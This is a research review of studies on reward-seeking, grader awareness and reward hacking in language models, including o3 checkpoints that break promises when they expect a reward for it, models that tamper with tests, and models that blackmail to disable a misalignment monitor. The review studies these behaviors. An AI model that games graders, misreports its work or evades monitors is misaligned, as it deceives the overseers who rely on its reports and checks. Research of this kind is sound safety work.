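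To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party each time. On three other coding tests, it failed for the version trained to please users, which on average favored the grader slightly. Højmark and colleagues think the training worked poorly on this version because the original model already leaned toward the grader. That's plausible, but the failure makes a small gap in either direction hard to interpret.

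They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. This training raised the average grader gap on the choice between comprehensions and loops from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood's researchers had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the method appears to detect something more general than a particular trick.

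### The grader gap in o3

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four o3 checkpoints, from early to late in the capability training. They tested three choices of coding style and all six pairings of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law. They fine-tuned two copies of the model for each combination, making 36 per checkpoint.

Across 14 coding tests, the average gap grew in the grader's favor no matter which party the grader was paired with. Pairings without the grader, such as users against the EU law, changed much less, so the model didn't become more responsive to authorities in general.

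The gap clearly grew on short Python problems. The evidence was weaker on a set of programming exercises that is probably the closest of the 14 to everyday work with a coding agent. There, the estimated probability that the gap had grown at all was only 60% to 81%, depending on the pairing. Højmark and colleagues don't know why, but the model may have recalled the documents less often in that setting.

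The honesty experiment has more obvious consequences. Its documents were about whether to finish a task by secretly breaking a rule or to admit failure. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task in which a supervisor made the model promise not to use an editing tool that turned out to be necessary. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

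| o3 checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise far more often than the early one when it believed that breaking it would be rewarded, and less often when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. In one transcript, it recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure, noted that its responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass, and then made the promise and broke it.

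The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it had read any documents. Believing that the grader rewards finishing therefore changed its behavior very little, as we would expect if it already believed this. In Log Falsification, the gap was likewise small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

(Højmark and colleagues report most of their results in log-odds, because percentages can't move much when they are already near 0 or 100. The log-odds of a rate $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. On that scale the early gap in the table is about 0.7 and the late one about 4.2.)

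### Motive or memory?

The most serious rival explanation for these results is that the late checkpoint was better at recalling the documents. Suppose the early checkpoint already cared just as much about graders but rarely recalled the documents while coding. Its gap would be small, and the gap would grow as recall improved over training, even though the motive hadn't changed.

The pairings without the grader don't rule this out. A model with no preference between users and EU law will show no gap between them, however well it remembers what users like and what the law requires.

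Some evidence suggests that recall did improve. All the checkpoints answered direct questions about the documents accurately, but on ten of the coding tests, among the longest chains of thought, the late checkpoint mentioned the documents' claims about 11% of the time and the early one about 1%. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only responses in which the model had correctly recalled a preference. The average gap still grew, with an estimated probability above 99% for each pairing with the grader. This is the right check, but it leaves very little data. On those ten tests, the check kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses, and on several it kept none.

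Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain why the gap grew, because the late checkpoint had a larger gap than the early one even among responses of similar length. The gap also grew when Højmark and colleagues measured it in percentages instead of log-odds.

A real increase in reward-seeking looks more likely than a pure memory effect, especially since metagaming increased in the same checkpoints without any added documents. The two explanations also overlap, because a model that more readily thinks of what graders like while it works has changed in a way that matters, even if its preferences haven't. The method can't show whether the model pursues reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The evidence also comes from only one training run of one model.

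### Grader awareness in Claude

Anthropic's 2026 system cards report similar results in its Claude models. These cases isolate the effect of capability training less well, because the training Anthropic examined also rewarded conduct and style, not only correct answers. They are still some evidence that the o3 results aren't peculiar to OpenAI.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes early snapshots that speculated about a grader nobody had mentioned. In one task, which was to add a promotional post to a scheduling tool, the model listed what "the grader probably checks", including a discount code and the absence of hashtags, and compared its work with that list. Anthropic worries that the model at this stage prioritized appearing to succeed over succeeding. Anthropic found no clear examples of such reasoning in the final model, which also behaved better overall than earlier ones.

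The final model's silence about graders isn't very reassuring by itself, since a model can think about them without writing it down. For Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activations into short English descriptions. The tool sometimes produces false descriptions, so Anthropic compared its output with a second, simpler measure, and the two broadly agreed. Grader awareness was common in coding tasks where another AI model judged part of the work and the model could exploit that judge. It grew during training, and the model almost never put it into words. Usually it was a passive belief that someone would grade the work. Less often, the model seemed to choose its actions to please the judge.

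Anthropic then suppressed the grader-related activity in the network. The model's reward fell, and in its messages to users it less often flagged small decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct or announced that it was following instructions. Its approach to the code stayed much the same. So awareness of the grader did affect behavior, but mostly by producing mildly annoying habits. In real coding sessions inside Anthropic, grader awareness was low.

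This result is limited because Anthropic studied a somewhat different version of the model from the one it released. Anthropic also didn't try the opposite experiment, increasing grader awareness to see whether the model would cheat more, which would better test whether the awareness is dangerous.

The pattern continues in Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026. Anthropic found that during training, the model wrote about its graders more in agentic coding tasks than in alignment tasks. Yet it successfully cheated in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent Claude model, so a model can evidently think about graders often without cheating often.

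### Does more capability training make alignment scores worse?

In an OpenAI experiment, a model with no safety training did not get steadily worse on alignment tests during capability training. We might expect a steady decline if reward-seeking grows during that training.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak, Raymond et al., 2026) tested how much a model's behavior depends on its pretraining prior. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents, including stories, news articles and textbook chapters, in which an AI faces a temptation and does the right thing. Another was trained on the same number of documents in which the AI does the wrong thing, and the third on neither set. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and RLVR on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with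 no safety training, and ended up about equally capable.

On multiple-choice questions about scenarios similar to those in the documents, the version trained on documents about good AIs did best and the version trained on documents about bad AIs did worst. The differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues found when they first used these documents, and the researchers say that the harm from the bad examples tended to disappear with reasoning training. On tests of agents, the three versions did about equally well on average.

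As reinforcement learning went on, scores in all three versions improved on six of the seven chat tests, all but blackmail, even though nothing in the training rewarded good conduct. The tests covered deception, compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models, and removing safety oversight, among other things.

Korbak and colleagues don't isolate why practice at mathematics and code raised the scores. Some of these tests probably reward understanding as well as good intentions, since a model has to see how a complicated rule applies before it can follow it. A model that gets better at working out what a test rewards would also score better, and the experiment didn't control for evaluation awareness. If that happened, the rising scores and o3's growing attention to graders could be two results of the same process. This is only a guess, because nobody has measured the grader gap in these models.

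The multiple-choice scores didn't follow the same trend, staying level or falling slightly during reinforcement learning for two of the three versions. Trends on the agent tests were mixed. So the experiment doesn't show that capability training makes models safer in general, but it counts against the idea that such training reliably makes a model worse across the board, even without safety training.

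The effect of OpenAI's documents faded, but the benefits of Anthropic's constitution training, studied by Kutasov and colleagues, lasted through later reinforcement learning. Differences in the training may explain this. Anthropic's later training included harmlessness tasks that reinforced what the documents taught, while OpenAI's had no safety content. Anthropic's documents also explained the principles and character that Claude should have, while OpenAI's were stories about fictional AIs making one choice or another. Perhaps a model is more likely to keep what it learns from documents when later training rewards applying it.

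The two companies' results also agree more than they seem to, because blackmail was an exception in OpenAI's experiment too. It was one of only two chat tests on which the good and bad documents led to clearly different scores, and the good documents led to the better score. (On the other test, which measures concern for people's long-term well-being, the version that had read about *bad* AIs did better, and the researchers have no good explanation.) Both sets of documents reduced blackmail compared with no documents. Most of Anthropic's evidence is about blackmail and similar scenarios, so it may come from an area where what a model reads matters unusually much.

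### What a before-and-after comparison can miss

The o3 checkpoints are the best evidence so far that capability training can change a model's motives. They support a broad version of taught misbehavior, in which the model learns to care about the grader without learning any particular bad act. They also show why comparing the number of bad acts before and after training can mislead. A model that cares about the grader behaves well wherever it expects good behavior to be rewarded, and it has often worked out that an alignment test is such a case. Its rate of misbehavior could therefore rise, fall or stay the same while its behavior comes to depend more on what it expects the grader to reward.

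Greater capability remains a partial rival explanation. A more capable model is better at guessing what a grader rewards, so an existing preference for pleasing graders would show up more often. The experiments with documents reduce this problem because every checkpoint learned directly what the grader favored, without having to guess. They don't remove it, because the late checkpoint recalled the documents much more often.

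The o3 results also lack a control. OpenAI compared early and late checkpoints of one run, but didn't compare that run with a similar amount of some other training. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of the early checkpoint. One would go through the usual reinforcement learning, and the other would learn to imitate correct solutions to the same problems, using only solutions that don't mention tests or graders. If the two copies became about equally capable but only the first developed a large grader gap, reinforcement learning would be the likely cause.

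## When a model learns to cheat in training, does wider misalignment follow?

If a model that learned to cheat on coding tests also became willing to sabotage or deceive people, a single flaw in training could explain misbehavior that otherwise looks unrelated. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in its own coding environments went on to misbehave in unrelated tests, according to the summary in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026).

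Wider misalignment after learning to cheat would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior leads to broad bad behavior. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, after being fine-tuned to give wrong advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. The researchers found a direction in the model's activations that responds to quotes from morally dubious characters and that became more active after the bad training. Pushing the original model in that direction made it misbehave, and pushing the retrained models the other way made them behave better.

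But cheating doesn't have to create a villain. A model rewarded for cheating could learn at least three different things:

- **A set of tricks.** The model learns ways to pass without doing the work, and uses them on tasks that resemble its training.
- **A drive for reward.** The model becomes reward-seeking, as the growing grader gap suggests o3 did. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic version as wanting a high reward on the current task. Such a model has little reason to sabotage anything when sabotage earns nothing.
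- **A bad character.** The model comes to behave like the kind of AI that cheats, so it also lies or does harm where no reward is at stake.

Anthropic's result suggests a bad character, which is the outcome that could connect edited test files to blackmail.

### How cheating gets started

Reinforcement learning can reward a trick only if the model tries it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies where the first attempts come from, using a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file that states the puzzle and the file that tests the answer. It earns reward whenever the test passes. A separate check, not used in training, records whether the arithmetic is right.

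Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. When o4-mini couldn't solve a puzzle, it had occasionally tampered with the files. Those solutions passed the test, so the usual filtering kept them. They made up 1.2% of the data, or fewer than 200 examples. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated 96% of the time, but Llama 3.1 8B still almost never did.

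When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples and retrained the Qwen model, cheating stayed near zero, even though the loophole was still open. So imitating those examples introduced the cheating, and reinforcement learning amplified it. A before-and-after comparison that treats reinforcement learning as the only possible cause would miss the role of imitation.

The cheating also spread to ordinary programming problems. Among the Qwen model's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38%. In the puzzles the model had tampered with the test, but here it typically wrote the visible tests' expected answers into its code. It had therefore learned more than one memorized trick, but this is still cheating on code, and Khalifa and colleagues didn't test for scheming or deceit.

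Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, quantify the same idea using mathematics problems graded by an AI judge. They multiply how often a model already produces a trick by how often the judge accepts it. Suppose a model writes 256 responses per training step. A trick that appears in 2% of them and that the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. A trick that the judge accepts 90% of the time but that appears in only 0.5% of responses earns about 1.2. The first should take hold sooner, although the judge is more vulnerable to the second. In all 12 main runs where cheating took hold, the trick with the highest product came first.

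However, those runs relied on tricks that Lyu and colleagues had planted through fine-tuning. Before that, only 19 of about 175,000 responses contained one. Cheating also took hold only on hard problems, where an accepted trick is often the only success in its group and so gets a large advantage. Training on problems that a model can mostly solve honestly may therefore be safer than the flaws in the grader suggest.

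*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) reports that models learned to exploit loopholes in four deliberately flawed training games, sometimes while their ordinary performance held steady or improved. The exploits carried over to other tasks in "structured but limited ways". IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, an account of the same work, calls them general skills, a stronger claim than the abstract makes. In one game, models graded their own answers and learned to claim success regardless of the truth when audits were rare. This is deceit, but training rewarded it directly, so it doesn't show that deceit spreads from other kinds of cheating.

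### The UK reproduction

Outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's experiment because its models and training environments are private. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, built an open version using the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained the models on difficult programming problems with tests that the models could cheat in three ways.

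The models learned about these flaws in one of two ways. In the prompted version, the instructions described the flaws and asked the model not to use them. In the other version, the instructions didn't mention the flaws, and the model learned about them through synthetic document fine-tuning on about 70,000 articles, papers and blog posts. The controls went through the same reinforcement learning with the flaws removed, which is the best design for testing taught misbehavior.

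All four models learned to cheat in most of the prompted runs. Both Olmo models also learned to cheat from the documents, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Wider misalignment appeared much less consistently than cheating. The table shows the four document runs in which the model learned to cheat.

| Model | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Two sets of questions | Published overall score |
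|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, run 1 | 65% | 4% | 2.5%, 5.5% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B, run 2 | 39% | 10% | 3.5%, 7.5% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 3 32B, run 1 | 25% | 9% | 2.1%, 1.5% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 3 32B, run 2 | 15% | 15% | 2.7%, 1.5% | 5.7% |

In the framing test, the model is a trading assistant whose program will expand if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, and the model can invent a violation. This test accounts for most of the overall score in three of the four runs. In the monitor test, the model can use blackmail to stop a system that would detect misaligned AIs.

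In the main prompted experiments, the most misaligned runs had overall scores of 4% to 6%. One run in a separate comparison of prompt wordings reached 8.6%, and runs that accidentally combined the documents with the prompts reached 15%. These figures are too low. They match the sum of the four test scores divided by six, apparently because two tests that Golechha and colleagues dropped still count as zeros. Dividing by four would raise a score of 12.8% to about 19%.

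For comparison, fine-tuning Olmo 3 32B on insecure code, the classic way to produce emergent misalignment, raised its overall score by only about 4 points. These models, or these tests, may not show much emergent misalignment from any training, so a score of 6% doesn't mean that cheating had a trivial effect compared with other methods.

The controls make the results harder to interpret. The 7B model's control also drifted toward misalignment, although its training had no flaws to exploit, so it is less clear that cheating caused the highest scores in the table. The 32B model did score significantly higher than its control. In the prompted experiments, the control was trained with a penalty for drifting from the original model, while several of the cheating runs had a weaker penalty or none, so cheating wasn't the only difference.

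Training on documents about cheating raised misalignment in two of the four models, Olmo 3 32B and GPT-OSS-120B, before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had not found this in its own model. Anyone who compared only the original and final models would have attributed the whole increase to reinforcement learning, when part of it came from the documents.

### A clearer spread in Llama

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found that misalignment spread much more consistently in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it on coding problems with deliberately wrong tests and hints about how to get around them, and repeated each version of the training four or five times. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, and there was no such rise in runs where it never learned to cheat.

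Models trained on a patched version of the problems scored low on misalignment, but this control may be weaker than it seems. If the patched problems kept their wrong tests, almost no attempt could earn a reward, and the model would have had very little to learn from. The misalignment score is also quite broad, since it includes framing a colleague and disrupting a monitor as well as an AI judge's ratings of whether the model did anything "disappointing".

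When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable in this case, the model still learned to cheat but scored about the same on misalignment tests as models that hadn't. This fits the idea that learning to cheat causes wider misalignment by giving the model a bad character, since permitted cheating is weak evidence of bad character. But the model may instead have learned to misbehave only when given such a prompt, which the tests left out. Golechha and colleagues tried similar prompts on Olmo 3 7B and saw no clear benefit.

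Jose and Stastny then tried to deliver the same message before the model learned to cheat, using about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then described cheating favorably, even under hostile questioning. Yet after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had not been given the documents. The documents alone had also raised its score on the monitor test. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents, despite their positive message, strengthened an existing association between cheating and bad AIs.

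### Cheating without a bad character

Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, left out the documents and the hints. They trained Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a varied set of flawed coding tasks and let the models find the flaws themselves. The models learned to overwrite tests, look up expected answers and tamper with the software that ran the tests. GPT-OSS often wrote in its chain of thought that it was going to cheat.

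Both models also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, but they scored close to zero on Anthropic's six misalignment tests. The exception was Kimi, which sometimes failed the monitor test, as it had before training. Results on a broader automated assessment also hardly changed. Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke a bad character by telling the models, partway through training, that cheating was unsafe and completely unacceptable. The models cheated less for a short time before starting to cheat more again, and their misalignment scores didn't change.

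To check that the models could become misaligned in ways the tests detect, Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned both on examples of bad behavior. Both became broadly misaligned, which makes the null result much more convincing. They acknowledge, however, that their reinforcement learning may have been too weak or too short, especially for Kimi.

Yudelson and Ivanov don't think the models acquired a strong drive for reward either. They conclude that the models mostly learned a toolkit for cheating, along with a mild preference for using it. The models cheated readily when a task looked like their training or when it was obvious how to score. On other tasks, they often tried one idea and gave up. In a maze task, for example, they could have found and exploited the file that calculated the reward, but they rarely looked for it.

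In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used some of the same tasks to test whether a good character protects a model from learning to cheat. They first trained GPT-OSS-20B on a set of principles that included never gaming an evaluation. The model still learned to cheat on code, even when the training continued to reward following the principles. But on short writing tasks that were unlike the coding tasks, it cheated less than a model without the character training. A model can therefore break a principle where breaking it is rewarded and still partly follow it elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that learning to cheat changes a model's whole character.

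### Why do the results differ?

Yudelson and Ivanov consider several explanations and don't settle on one. Planted knowledge may matter. A model trained on text about "reward hacking" may already associate it with malicious AIs, so practicing it would strengthen that association, while a model that finds the same trick on its own may associate it only with passing. Jose and Stastny's documents fit this idea well. Llama also became misaligned without any documents, but the hints in its prompt may have had a similar effect.

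The variety of tricks is another possible explanation, but researchers disagree about whether more variety would increase or reduce misalignment. Golechha and colleagues think that their three tricks were too easy to memorize, and that more variety would force a model to learn something general and become more misaligned as a result. A reader of their post found some support for memorization. With its chain of thought deleted, one of their released models still cheated in all 20 attempts, which looks more like an automatic response than a motivated one. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that a few repeated tricks may teach a model to see itself as a cheater, while many different ones teach it a set of techniques. Their own results fit this suggestion, but they doubt that their tasks were more varied than Anthropic's.

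The starting model probably matters too. Wider misalignment was clearest in Llama and Olmo versions that hadn't been trained as reasoning models. It was weak or absent in GPT-OSS and Kimi, which had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. But o3-mini, a reasoning model, also became broadly misaligned when OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward it for wrong information or insecure code. The effect was stronger in a version that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so earlier safety training may limit the spread. However, OpenAI's grader was designed to reward bad answers, which teaches bad character more directly than a coding test that happens to have a flaw.

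Even so, rewarded cheating isn't a good general explanation for blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues' base model often chose blackmail without any reinforcement learning of its own, so a model doesn't have to practice cheating first. Cheating could still have made blackmail more likely in particular models.

Cheating may also lead to wider misalignment less often than the published studies suggest. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post says that several private attempts to produce emergent misalignment this way failed, some of them before Anthropic's paper, and were not published for that reason. The commenter gives no numbers, and some attempts may have failed because the models never learned to cheat. A failed attempt counts against the claim that cheating leads to wider misalignment only if the model cheated reliably and still behaved well elsewhere. Yudelson and Ivanov's is one of the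 few described in enough detail to tell.

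## Could greater ability alone explain the misbehavior?

According to the new ability explanation, a weaker model may have been just as willing to cheat or blackmail people as a stronger one, but not good enough at it. To blackmail Kyle, a model has to connect his affair with the plan to wipe it, see that this gives it leverage, and write a threat that might work. A model that loses track partway through won't be recorded as blackmailing him, even if it would have done so with more skill.

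*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability as, roughly, something a model would usually succeed at if it tried. Many tests of misbehavior count only successes, so they mix how often a model tries with how good it is. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) lists this mixing among the common faults of propensity tests. We can separate the parts by writing the observed rate as

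$$P(\text{notices the chance}) \times P(\text{tries} \mid \text{notices}) \times P(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{tries})$$

Suppose a weak model notices 10% of its chances to cheat, tries to take 20% of those, and succeeds in 25% of its attempts. Its observed rate is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25, or 0.5%. A stronger model notices 60%, also tries 20% of the time, and succeeds in 80% of its attempts, so its rate is 9.6%. The rate is 19 times higher although willingness is the same. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

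Greater ability can also lower the rate of cheating, because a model that can do a task honestly doesn't need to cheat to succeed. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzle games with a hidden solution file and a bug they could exploit. Most models cheated more as the games got harder. If the two models in the example cheat only on tasks they can't do honestly, and the weak one fails 60% of tasks and the strong one 10%, their cheating rates become 0.3% and about 1%, which shrinks the gap between them from 19-fold to about threefold.

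The middle factor doesn't measure disposition alone either. A stronger model notices subtler chances to misbehave, which may be more or less tempting than the obvious ones, and it may try more often because it expects to succeed.

### Measuring the factors separately

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, measured whether a model noticed exploits separately from whether it cheated. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model from the Qwen family with reinforcement learning, using tests with three flaws. At each checkpoint, they showed it the same finished solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how a wrong solution could pass. The model began explaining exploits around step 103 and cheating regularly around step 164.

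At step 180, when the model was cheating 40% of the time, the researchers made a copy and replaced the flawed tests with an honest reward. The copy's cheating fell to 3%, but its score for recognizing exploits stayed near 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they brought the flawed tests back, the copy was cheating regularly again within 22 steps. So a model's cheating rate can fall more than tenfold while its ability to recognize exploits hardly changes.

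The comparison of model sizes is better evidence that greater ability explains the misbehavior. After the same training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 0.10 for recognizing exploits and cheated 8% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.62 and cheated 48% of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.78 and cheated 65% of the time. The smallest model may have cheated less because it usually couldn't work out how. But these models learned to recognize exploits largely because the flawed tests rewarded them for it, so training also taught them to misbehave. The questions used to measure recognition also nearly give the exploit away, so a high score doesn't show that a model would notice one by itself.

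Roth and colleagues' word game shows the role of noticing more directly. Models played ten games in a row and remembered the earlier ones. Three models often took several games to find the file with the hidden answer, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. Finding the file seems to have been the main obstacle for those models, although they may have kept cheating just because they saw that they had cheated before. Two other models never cheated in this game, and the result doesn't show whether they were unwilling to cheat or just never looked for the file.

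A tester can measure willingness to misbehave by giving every model the means to do so. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave models a safe tool and a harmful tool for the same task. The instructions described the damage the harmful tool would do and forbade its use. The safe tool always returned an error, and messages put the model under growing pressure to finish. The harmful tool needed no inputs, so using it took almost no skill. OpenAI's o3 used it in 10.5% of scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79.0%.

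Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o used the harmful tool 46.1% of the time, o3-mini 33.2%, o4-mini 15.8% and o3 10.5%. This is the exact reverse of their order in Thaman's cheating tests, where GPT-4o cheated least and o3 most. The two tests probably measure different kinds of willingness, because a model can avoid serious harm yet still be willing to skip a step. If they measured the same willingness, the reversal would be strong evidence that o3 cheats more than GPT-4o because it is better at finding shortcuts. Some of the difference in harmful tool use also comes from the tools' alarming names. When the harmful tool had an innocent name, o4-mini used it 59.3% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o (61.4%), though the instructions still forbade it.

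The last factor is whether attempts to cheat succeed. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that models cheated unprompted on 30.5% of open-ended research tasks, and acknowledged that such a rate "mixes willingness with ability". They then gave models permission to game the scoring on 16 tasks whose pass marks were higher than the best honest results the researchers had obtained. The models succeeded in 74.6% of 677 attempts. Current models therefore often have the skill to cheat when they don't use it. But we can't divide one rate by the other to get willingness, because the tasks differed and permission to cheat is also a clue that cheating is possible.

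In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions and told models that the instructions took priority, so models could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of these impossible tasks, which was based on real software projects. Models that did better on the original, solvable tasks generally cheated more.

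This trend fits the new ability explanation, but it isn't a clean measure of propensity, because a model that tries to cheat and fails gets the same score as one that never tries. Part of the trend may be that stronger models cheat more competently. Willingness clearly matters too. On a set of shorter programming problems, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, even though it can't have taken away the model's ability to cheat. GPT-5's score on the solvable versions didn't change significantly.

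### Harmfulness scores reward competence

Some graders of harmful chat responses build the same mixture into their scores. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wanted to stop researchers from counting useless answers as successful jailbreaks. Their score for a response is

$$(1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. Suppose two models each refuse half of all harmful requests. If the weaker model's answers average 0.4 for being specific and convincing, its overall score is 0.20. If the stronger model's answers average 0.9, its score is 0.45. The second model is more dangerous, so the score is doing its job, but it isn't any more willing to help.

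Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks tended to make models less capable. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested five Claude models on harmless biology questions and found that stronger models lose less capability. A jailbreak that gets past refusals equally often could therefore earn a higher harmfulness score on a newer, stronger model. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) recommends reporting the rate of non-refusal next to the rate of actual compliance. Reporting both would help here because non-refusal is closer to willingness. However, *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the non-refusal rate counts an answer as a safety failure even if the answer is wrong.

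Yong and Bach found that s1.1 leaned toward helping before it had generated any text, so greater ability probably doesn't explain why it became so much more harmful than the chat model it came from.

### Harmful goals that a model has to infer

Ability could also matter because a model that can combine information from a long document can work out a goal that nobody has stated, and that goal may be harmful. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 models refuse when the goal they infer is harmful.

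The experiment used 100 harmful requests. In the control condition, the request appeared word for word in the text. In the other three conditions, the text contained only incomplete pieces of it. The simplest had two pieces that fit together directly, the next had three that the model had to follow in order, and the hardest had four and required the model to infer a missing link. The final question was always the same and was neutral. The pieces appeared either alone or scattered through a book excerpt of up to 64,000 tokens.

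| | Request stated | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra text | 100% | 60% | 54% | 52% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 45% | 41% | 40% |

These are average shares of "safe" responses. The models almost always handled the stated request safely, even in a long text, so length alone isn't the main problem.

Fu and colleagues also tested whether the models could piece together a goal that had been split up. They split harmless goals the same way as the harmful ones, and GPT-OSS-20B worked out 95% to 100% of them. With four pieces in the longest text, it worked out every harmless goal but responded safely to only 40% of the harmful ones.

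The label "safe" covers every response that does not completely fulfill the harmful goal, including those in which the model misunderstands the pieces. This may explain why one of DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter models was safe more often with four pieces (47.5%) than with two (29%). The model more likely failed to solve the harder puzzle than refused because the request was harmful.

Safety training designed for reasoning models helped, but not equally. Fu and colleagues tested two safety-tuned versions of that distilled model:

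| Version | Request stated | Goal inferred (average) | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 34% | 1.6% |
| SafePath | 100% | 82% | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 | 100% | 55% | 36.4% |

Both versions always handled the stated request safely, but handled the inferred one safely less often. They also refused harmless prompts far more often, so some of the improvement may come from a general reluctance to answer rather than better recognition of harmful goals.

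New ability and a gap in safety training both seem to contribute. A model must be able to combine the pieces to fulfill the goal, but that ability doesn't explain why a model refuses a stated request but helps when it infers the same request. The best explanation is that safety training mostly taught models to refuse requests they can read, and that this carries over only partly to goals they infer. More capable models also don't always behave worse. With no extra text, GPT-4.1 was safe 17% to 27% of the time, depending on the number of pieces, while GPT-5.2 was safe 76% to 92% of the time.

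More reasoning also made models safer. In the longest texts, GPT-OSS-120B's safety rate rose from 12% at low reasoning effort to 63% at high effort. The chains of thought of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B suggest that more reasoning helps models recognize harm. In texts of 16,000 tokens, it failed to recognize the goal as harmful in 72.7% of low-effort responses and 13.0% of high-effort ones. A model needs one ability to work out the goal and another to recognize that it is harmful, and at low effort the first seems stronger than the second. The simple formula includes noticing only as a step toward misbehavior and leaves out that noticing harm is also a step toward refusing.

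### Why ability isn't enough

The strongest models often aren't the ones that misbehave most, so greater ability alone doesn't explain the misbehavior. Newer Claude models blackmail less than Claude 4 did. In Thaman's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of tasks, more than Sonnet 4.5, and neither model cheated. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

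Models of similar ability can also behave very differently. In Roth and colleagues' games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 58.3% of the time when it played honestly and GLM-5.1 won 56.9%, but Sonnet cheated in 9.5% of its runs and GLM in 25.9%. In the simulated crimes of *VirtualCrime* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 carried out their plans almost equally well but differed widely in how readily they did more harm than necessary.

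Across models, the link between general ability and misbehavior is weak. Sehwag and colleagues found a correlation near zero. Huang and colleagues, using at most 17 models, report that unprompted cheating has a rank correlation of 0.11 with one index of general ability and −0.41 with a coding benchmark. *SpecBench* (2026) finds a smaller "reward hacking gap" in stronger models. This gap is how much worse a model's code does on hidden tests than on visible ones. Honest but brittle code would also produce a gap, so the finding is little evidence about willingness to cheat.

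This evidence rules out the claim that ability alone determines how much a model misbehaves. It does not refute the modest form of the new ability explanation, that more ability raises the rate of misbehavior *if the disposition stays the same*. The strongest models have usually also had the most safety training, which could hide this effect in a comparison across models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, sensibly does not infer any general effect of scale from such comparisons.

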